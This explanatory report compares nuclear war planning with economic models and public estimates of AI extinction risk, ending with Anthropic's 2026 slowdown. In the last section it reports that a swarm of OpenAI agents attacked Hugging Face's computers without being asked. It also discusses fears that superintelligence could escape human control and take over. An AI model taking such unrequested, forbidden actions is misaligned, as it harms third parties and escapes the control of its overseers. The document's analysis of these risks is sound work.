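| Strike considered first | Supported that strike | Supported either strike when both were available |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

The researchers attribute the increase in the second row to comparison, since 100,000 deaths seemed better beside 2 million. One respondent who changed sides wrote, "it's kind of like a bargain." But comparison explains only part of the increase, because some people would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million, and they could change their answer without being misled. In the first group, 31.6 percent supported the smaller strike when it was the only one offered, which gives a rough estimate of how many such people to expect. The remaining increase, about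 8 points, is a better measure of how much the larger figure made the smaller one easier to accept.

Adding the larger strike made almost no difference to people who had already judged the smaller one. The order matters because officials usually saw the large figure first. Kaysen's readers knew what SIOP-62 would do before they saw his alternative, and Nixon and Kissinger heard about the full plan before they asked for limited options.

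The comparison also had the opposite effect on a few respondents. Fifty-nine who had supported a strike switched to the ground war when they saw both strikes together, and some wrote that they no longer wanted any civilians to die.

People's existing attitudes affected their choices much more than the order of the options did. The researchers asked about eight opinions they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty. Among people who held five or more, 47 percent preferred the strike killing 100,000, compared with about 10 percent of those who held one or none.

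The experiment is good evidence that a worse alternative can make a terrible option easier to choose, but it is weaker evidence about war planning. The respondents were not officials, nobody would die because of their answers, and the Iran in the scenario could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Respondents still chose the ground war about 70 percent of the time.

### Cohn's year among defence intellectuals

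In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Carol Cohn (1987) described how working with strategic ideas affected her over time. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy with 47 other college teachers, then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. She wanted to understand how likeable and decent men could talk so calmly about nuclear war. She attended their lectures, argued with them and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

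Cohn first noticed the euphemisms. The strategists called weapons that released less of their energy as radiation "clean bombs", and civilian deaths "collateral damage". She found the vocabulary fun to use, and mastering it made her feel that the weapons were under control. The more she talked this way, the less frightened she was of nuclear war. Within a few weeks she had stopped noticing the language, and she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. Other newcomers told her that the discussions had stopped bothering them too.

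Cohn doubted that plainer words would help much, because the strategists were reasoning about weapons instead of people. She quoted an argument that if an attacker must use two missiles to destroy one, the attacker "ends up worse off than the aggressed". The attacker is worse off only in having fewer missiles left, and the comparison leaves out the deaths and devastation in the other country. Cohn thought the strategists would agree that it was reasonable to ask whether the weapons protected anyone, but would call this a separate question outside their expertise. Her account gives some direct support to the idea that technical goals displace the decision about whether to act.

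Cohn's account is one person's experience at one centre. She had no comparison group, and she was not studying the staff in Omaha or the president's advisers. Her politics also changed much less than her feelings. The language dulled her horror but did not make her want to use the weapons. At one point she became excited about a new argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then was appalled that she had needed a military reason.

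Cohn's evidence concerns language more than casualty figures, which might have a different effect. Someone who cites a figure of 10 million deaths is at least talking about the dead. Cohn used that same number in her example of plain speech about a "limited" attack.

Cohn also doubted that the strategists' reasoning determined policy, and suggested that it was more often a "gloss" on decisions officials had made for other reasons. Kaufmann's description of assured destruction as a "white lie" fits this view. If she was right, the figures mainly helped officials defend plans they already wanted.

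In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), Colleen Larkin reports a similar change in herself. She first read Cohn as a student in 2016, went on to study nuclear strategy, and became so used to the jargon that she sometimes felt frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from it. Her account is not fully independent evidence, because she knew from Cohn what to expect. She also saw nuclear policy professionals come close to a fistfight over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" exchange, so the language had not numbed everyone. Larkin treats it as an open question whether such language makes decision-makers more willing to use nuclear weapons.

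### Leaders who were shocked

Many leaders reacted to casualty estimates with disbelief or dread rather than growing calmer, which suggests that the estimates did not steadily make nuclear war more acceptable. When officials briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1955 on what hydrogen bombs would do, he at first refused to believe it, and according to Burr they had to brief him again before he accepted the analysis. Dulles had announced the policy of massive retaliation in January 1954, before he believed the estimates of what carrying it out would mean.

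Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official under Nixon and later secretary of defense, described a lasting "imbalance" between the ability to inflict deaths and the "reluctance to accept or cause large numbers of deaths". His description implies that casualty figures had not removed this reluctance. Kennedy's remark about the human race, Nixon's worry about the "kill results" and Reagan's "most sobering" briefing also suggest that it persisted.

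These reactions are a biased sample because aides and historians are more likely to record a president's horror than a meeting in which nobody was upset. The leaders also kept their nuclear forces and most of the plans.

Estimates of American deaths changed official judgements most clearly. A 1967 interagency report described by Burr estimated that a surprise Soviet attack could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and could kill 91 million by 1968. As such estimates rose, officials lost confidence that the United States would come out of a war ahead. The same report put Soviet deaths from American retaliation at 77 million in 1964 and 81 million in 1967, but officials had earlier been confident despite estimates on that scale. Respondents in Slovic's surveys showed a similar bias. Raising the American toll from an unstated number to 40,000 increased support for the smaller strike by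 36 points, while raising the Iranian toll twentyfold never reduced support by more than 14.

### The nuclear taboo and its critics

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a moral prohibition that developed after Hiroshima. She argues that American leaders came to see first use as illegitimate as well as dangerous. Her best cases are wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and Iraq, where fear of direct nuclear retaliation cannot easily explain American restraint.

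Leaders could feel constrained by the taboo on atomic weapons without sharing it. According to the minutes of a March 1953 National Security Council meeting, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. This is unusually direct evidence that senior officials wanted to normalize the weapons, though they did not succeed.

Critics offer other explanations for the restraint. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, and according to Slovic and his colleagues, American leaders held back partly because they feared escalation with the Soviet Union and China. They also worried, in this account, about their country's reputation and about appearing racist if they bombed another Asian population. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls non-use a "tradition" that rests largely on reputation and self-interest, and that leaders could abandon more easily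 than a taboo.

Survey researchers question how deep the prohibition on using nuclear weapons goes. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these had a clear military advantage over conventional ones. If the prohibition kept people from even considering nuclear weapons, their usefulness should not change people's views so readily. Slovic and his colleagues draw the same conclusion because support for using them rose with the number of soldiers at risk.

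These surveys are stronger evidence against a public taboo than against Tannenwald's account of leaders, because a president faces advisers, allies and possible retaliation, which an online questionnaire cannot reproduce. Reid Pauly found in 2018 that American officials and experts who played war games during the Cold War were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though their decisions were hypothetical, like those in the surveys.

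The long period without nuclear weapons being used is evidence against the strongest version of the normalization claim, that familiarity with casualty estimates makes leaders willing to carry out nuclear war plans. It doesn't show that the estimates had no effect, because fear of retaliation or a moral prohibition could have outweighed that effect.

### Those who wrote the plans and those who would order them

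Accepting a nuclear war plan could mean different things to the officers who prepared it and the presidents who might order it. The officers could treat a large attack as a technical assignment, while a president could approve the plan as a threat and still be unwilling to carry it out.

The staffs showed much less discomfort with the large attacks than the presidents did. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the SIOP was satisfactory and that changing it would weaken it, according to documents Burr collected. When Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command in March 1970 to learn more, its commander later reported that his officers had deliberately not discussed "certain aspects of the SIOP". This is direct evidence that the officers kept part of the plan secret even from the president's national security adviser, who was trying to change it.

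The planning staffs probably accepted the war plans more because they had damage requirements to meet and each person's task was narrow than because large death tolls had numbed them. The guidance for SIOP-62 set levels of damage, not deaths, and the 1974 guidance still required up to a 90 percent probability of damage against some targets. Officers could work on such a plan for years without needing to know how many people it would kill.

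A requirement to count deaths might have restrained planners. In 2013 the Obama administration began applying the laws of war, including the rule of proportionality, to nuclear targeting. Burr could not establish whether planners now estimate civilian deaths to follow that rule.

For presidents, the danger was that a smaller figure would make an attack seem usable. In December 1973, members of the State Department's planning staff warned Kissinger that limited options could lead to "overconfidence" that nuclear escalation would work in many situations. Kissinger wrote on their memorandum that it was a good paper but he disagreed with much of it. No president ordered such an attack, so nobody can know whether the warning was right. In Slovic's results, people who had first considered 2 million deaths were the most likely to accept 100,000, which suggests that a leader's horror at the full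 plan would not necessarily keep them from accepting a smaller attack.

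## Economic models of an acceptable chance of AI extinction

Officials who estimated the deaths in a nuclear war assumed that the war had started. Some economists and philosophers now calculate instead how large a chance of human extinction from AI would be worth taking. Their models rely on expected value, as did Lackey's comparison of deterrence with disarmament. Depending on the assumptions, the acceptable chance ranges from zero to nearly 100 percent.

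### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a yearly rate g while it runs, but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to run it. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT) and then stays there. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes all the growth and risk occur at once.

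Society wants the T that gives the highest value of e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility, or welfare, that a person gets from consuming c. Being dead counts as zero. Running the AI slightly longer makes survivors richer, which adds utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. It also puts everything at risk, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives

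v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and they will pay more to stay alive, so v rises until it reaches g/δ.

Suppose the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Then g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. In the table, c is a multiple of today's consumption.

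| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

A society with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while a society with γ of 2 would accept about 4 percent. But at a yearly risk of 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, and neither society should turn the AI on. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent. Jones calls both of his risk values "completely made up".

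### Why the answer changes so much

When γ is 2, utility in this model is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and would approach 7 as wealth grew without limit. That is a gain of only a sixth, so nobody with this utility function would accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it.

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and consuming 55 times as much raises it from 6 to 10. Multiplying 10 by the 67 percent chance of survival gives an expected utility of 6.7, so accepting a one-in-three risk of killing everyone in exchange for this extra consumption improves expected welfare by only about 12 percent.

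Jones does not recommend that gamble. He points out that if γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this implication unappealing and notes that many economists use higher values of γ.

He built a second model in which society either adopts AI permanently, facing the whole risk once at the start, or never adopts it. The economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

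| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For the more cautious societies, living longer matters far more than getting richer. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of those extra years. With γ of 2 and 10 percent growth, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk about sixfold, whereas going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises it by less than half.

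### Bostrom's comparison of life-years

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the benefit of longer life instead of economic growth. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence is not safe either.

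He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it increases expected life-years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%.

This break-even point depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent limit also depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year. With a 3 percent yearly discount rate, which Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, it falls to about 44 percent.

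Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, leaves out possibilities he considers too exotic, and says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In the PDF of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version posted to an online forum, he calls this "plausible" and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. "Plausible" fits the evidence better, since nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing.

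### The option to wait

The 97 percent limit comes from comparing launching immediately with never launching. If safety research can reduce the risk, launching later is a third choice. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate r while people continue to die at their present rate, m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, the death rate is m₁ = 1/1,400 a year.

Waiting gives people a little more ordinary life and a safer launch, but some of them die before it happens. Setting Bostrom's expected gains and losses equal shows that people should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

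(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With no safety progress, r is zero and the formula gives 97 percent again. The table shows how quickly the limit falls when safety research makes progress. The second column comes from the formula, and the waiting times are Bostrom's.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
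|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research halves the risk every year, launching at a 5 percent risk would be a mistake, even though that is far below the break-even point of 97 percent. The break-even point is therefore of little help in deciding what risk to accept when waiting is possible. Discounting lengthens the wait when research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

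Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He would base the exact deployment date on safety tests. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

Jones acknowledged that he had left out safety spending and the possibility of delay. He cited work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if some of the damage is irreversible, as extinction is.

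Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) made two of the changes missing from Jones's first model. Allowing the economy to grow by 2 percent a year without AI cut the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15 in the case where it had the largest effect. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, that would reduce the accepted chance of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent. A six-month pause that made AI slightly safer raised expected welfare by as much as 3.27 percent in some cases, but lowered it by around 0.4 percent in others because discounting reduces the value of delayed growth.

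### People who are not yet born

Bostrom's comparison leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Suppose that for each person now alive, humanity's survival would lead to 10,000 years of life for people born later, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Adding those years to both sides of his inequality lowers the break-even risk from 97 percent to 12 percent. With 100,000 years, it falls to 1.3 percent. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, when future generations are counted, very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

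The discount rate can determine whether a risk of extinction is acceptable in these models. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain that if people do not discount the future, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and no finite gain can make up for losing it. With any positive discount rate, faster growth now might outweigh later extinction, even if that extinction were certain.

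Jones found the same effect when AI affects only consumption. The acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk. With γ of 2 and infinite consumption, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would also live longer and the population would grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a constant number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

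These high figures assume that the death rate would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine eventually achieved the same gains, AI would offer future generations much less benefit for the same risk of extinction. Bostrom similarly argues that people now alive could reasonably wait decades for a safer AI if they expected effective anti-ageing treatments in the meantime.

### Who takes the gamble

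A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. Jones and Bostrom both calculate what would be best for the population as a whole, without requiring the people at risk to consent. Anscombe would have objected to treating consent as unnecessary only if the deaths were intended, and here they are not. The people at risk are more like those in the neutral countries that American fallout would have reached, who had no say in the war plan.

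Both models imply that people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble than rich people. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the date forward. He accepts that their actual preferences may differ, for example because grandparents care about their grandchildren.

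Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly better than his advice to pause before deploying it.

The people who would make the decision might also gain more from it than everyone else. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take larger gambles than is best for humanity. Safer techniques might then fail to reduce the risk of extinction, presumably because such actors would launch sooner, much as Kahn's shelters might have made leaders bolder.

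### Numbers nobody has measured

Nuclear analysts could at least check their estimates of blast deaths against Hiroshima. There is no comparable record for superintelligent AI, so the risk, the benefits and the rate of safety progress are all guesses. Binder calls any estimate of how much risk to accept very speculative, although he was surprised how easily accepting a few percent chance of extinction could look rational.

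Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With γ of 2, both estimates are above the 4.9 percent limit he calculated for faster growth alone but well below the 29 percent limit if AI also halves the death rate. The decision to go ahead would then depend on a medical forecast that nobody can verify.

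In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected his results on how long a pause should last, and that the corrected code found pauses worthwhile in cases where the original had not.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He concedes that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risks. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for producing a number for a government to use.

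### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones later used the same method to argue for caution in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

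The right amount of spending also depends on how well it works. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present population, the best share rises to 29.5 percent.

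Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of output, with no weight given to future generations. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, mainly because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. In 65 percent it was at least 1 percent of output. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he cannot give the exact right number.

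These results are compatible with his earlier ones. A society with γ of 2 could accept a 1 percent risk to get 10 percent growth and still want to spend heavily on reducing that risk. Someone who knew only the first calculation might conclude that a 1 percent risk needed no further attention.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on this analysis rather than on the value of all future generations, because relying on the latter would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

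Jones thinks companies left to themselves will almost certainly get the balance wrong, because much of the harm from their decisions would fall on other people. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

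## Whether stated probabilities of AI catastrophe make proceeding easier

Jones and Bostrom asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting. People who build AI have more often estimated that chance and continued their work. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.

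According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Someone who says this and keeps working on AI may have grown used to the idea of extinction or may be trying to prevent it.

### What each number refers to

The best-known estimates lie between 10 and 25 percent, but they refer to different events and periods. Besides Hubinger's, they come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI; and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. To compare estimates over different periods, suppose that the risk is the same every year. A probability P over n years then implies a yearly risk of

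1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Event | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 1% |
| Hinton, before July 2026 | about 10% | AI contributes to human extinction | 30 years | 0.35% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | about 14% (mean) | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 0.15% |
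| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | not stated | unknown |
| Musk, July 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction or catastrophe | not stated | unknown |
| Musk, September 2026 | about 10% | A bad outcome | not stated | unknown |

The last column is only a rough guide because it is based on a constant risk from AI, which few people expect. By that measure, Hubinger's 10 percent is about three times as high as Hinton's 10 percent and about seven times as high as the survey's 14 percent.

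Hinton's three-decade figure comes from IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years*, while Axios gives his estimate as 10 to 20 percent without specifying a time period. The survey mean, from Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)*, is higher than the medians of 5 and 10 percent that Jones cited, probably because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

Even careful readers change these numbers as they repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his estimate as the chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", although the article itself has "within the next decade". Both errors may come from mixing up Hubinger's estimate with the claim in Coxon's post that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.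 The mistake is as easy to make as confusing casualties with deaths, and it shortens the period from ten years to about four.

Amodei gave his figure at a public event on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent and of things going "really, really well" at 75 percent. Axios took the question to be about the destruction of humanity, but his words could cover much more. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* counted badly misused AI and threats to whole societies among the bad outcomes. The two probabilities add up to 100 percent, leaving no chance of an outcome in between, so he was probably giving a rough impression rather than a forecast.

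Musk's estimate is also less clear than the headlines suggest. IBTimes UK reported that he repeated his 10 to 20 percent figure to *The Economist* in July 2026. But according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), the interviewer asked whether the risk of killer robots ending civilization was still 10 to 20 percent, and Musk did not deny it. Two months later, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), he told China Media Group that the chance of a good outcome was about 90 percent and the chance of a bad one 10 percent. He may have become more optimistic or picked the lower end of the same range.

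### Why a number might make it easier to continue

One argument is that repeating these probabilities normalizes catastrophe. When the head of an AI company gives a 25 percent chance of disaster and keeps developing AI, listeners may conclude that 25 percent is an ordinary risk in the industry. Discussion can then shift from whether to build the technology to how far to reduce the probability of disaster. A later estimate of 10 percent may seem reassuring by comparison, much as a strike killing 100,000 people seemed better to Slovic's respondents after they had considered one killing 2 million.

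Stating a middling probability can also make the speaker seem reasonable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He complained that some of the least sensible people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up Amodei's message as an admission that AI might kill everyone, with advice to be "careful not to take it too seriously or speak that too plainly". He thought Amodei had ruled out most measures that would require large sacrifices. This is close to the normalization argument, but Mowshowitz was criticizing Amodei's whole position, not the use of probabilities.

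Musk is the clearest example of acceptance. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, and would at least like to be alive to see it. A year later he said he could see no way to stop AI, and NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* quotes him as adding that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". This goes further than resignation, which might lead someone to continue only because he thinks AI can't be stopped.

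However, the number probably didn't change his mind. IBTimes UK traces the same 10 to 20 percent estimate back to March 2025. In 2014 he compared AI to "summoning the demon" without giving a percentage, and a year later he helped found OpenAI, now Anthropic's main rival. His attitude could also be explained by his hope that AI will bring "incredible abundance for all", or by his ownership of a company that sells it.

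#### A risk that depends on what people do

Amodei has come to criticize such numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to imagining AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it. He had made the same point on CNN that September. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes him as saying that he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, but now preferred to separate the paths that go well from those that go badly.

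The difference is easy to show. Let q be the chance that companies take enough care, a the risk of catastrophe if they do and b the risk if they don't. The overall probability is

P = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose one researcher thinks the risk is 10 percent whatever companies do. Another thinks it is 2 percent if companies take care and 18 percent if they don't, and expects them to take care half the time. Both have a p(doom) of 10 percent, but the first has no reason to support a slowdown, while the second thinks that ensuring care would cut the risk to 2 percent. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, similarly pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much an intervention would change the risk, and that it is unclear how a p(doom) deals with this.

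Quoting a p(doom) alone can therefore encourage fatalism, because the number leaves out what anyone could do. This is a good objection, but it does not apply to conditional estimates such as the one Axios quotes from Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expected humanity to lose control permanently if someone built superintelligence without "more robust alignment", meaning better ways to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

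#### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have mostly not focused on stated probabilities. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no percentage. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objected that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. That criticism concerns the kind of disaster people imagine, so it would apply equally whether or not they gave a percentage.

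Shendruk's objection to p(doom) implies the opposite of the normalization argument. She thinks a figure of 10 percent has no data behind it, makes a wild claim sound scientific, and distracts people from what the industry is doing. If she is right, the numbers make extinction seem more likely than the evidence warrants, which would normally make people less willing to proceed.

### The numbers as warnings

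Outside the AI companies, people mostly took the numbers as a reason to stop. Axios reported "an online panic" after Hubinger's post and pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Within days Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators.

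The same figure seems to affect insiders and outsiders differently. According to Axios, people inside an AI laboratory sometimes use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Researchers had discussed such estimates for years, while many members of the public first heard them that week. Similarly, Cohn stopped being frightened after weeks among the nuclear strategists, while presidents who heard a briefing once or twice were often shocked. Each group's reaction is therefore poor evidence about the other's, and the researchers' calm may still have been numbness despite the public reaction in September.

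Those who defend stating the numbers can also argue that people would otherwise hear less candid statements. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers who express fear in private choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press. Amodei made a similar charge in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. If builders believe their work has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the people at risk need to know this before they can object.

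A warning does not need a number, but "could kill us all" might mean one chance in ten or one in a million, and the comparison with an aircraft only works once somebody says which. Listeners can also hold a speaker to a number. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome. In September 2026 he told CNN that the chance was "not all that high", that it was very low on the right path and that it could be higher on the wrong one. He gave no probability for either path, or for which of them the industry was on. A listener would find "not all that high" easier to accept than 25 percent, and harder to dispute.

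### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic continued to build more capable models for a year after Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate, and then he called for a slowdown. The lack of a slowdown in 2025 suggests that stating the probability did not prompt people to act, but his later call for one suggests that it did not make him complacent either.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) came out in September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither reason was a probability of extinction. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, and he thought an extra year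 or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Bostrom makes the same argument about timing. On this argument, an executive could have held a high p(doom) throughout and still had a reason to continue until now, so continuing does not by itself show that he had stopped worrying about the risk.

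Public alarm probably helped the proposal. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that people would be receptive to Amodei's worries because Coxon's post had already made them mainstream. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in reply that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, and promised to admit independent evaluators as Anthropic had. Musk also supported the essay, two months after saying that a stop button perhaps should not be pressed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

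On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic had since delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, had had nearly the same access as employees since mid-October.

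Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, and a company that had simply got used to the danger would have had little reason to take them. But they were small compared with the risks its own staff described. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

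Anthropic also had commercial reasons to support a slower race. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when the second essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to harm the business much.

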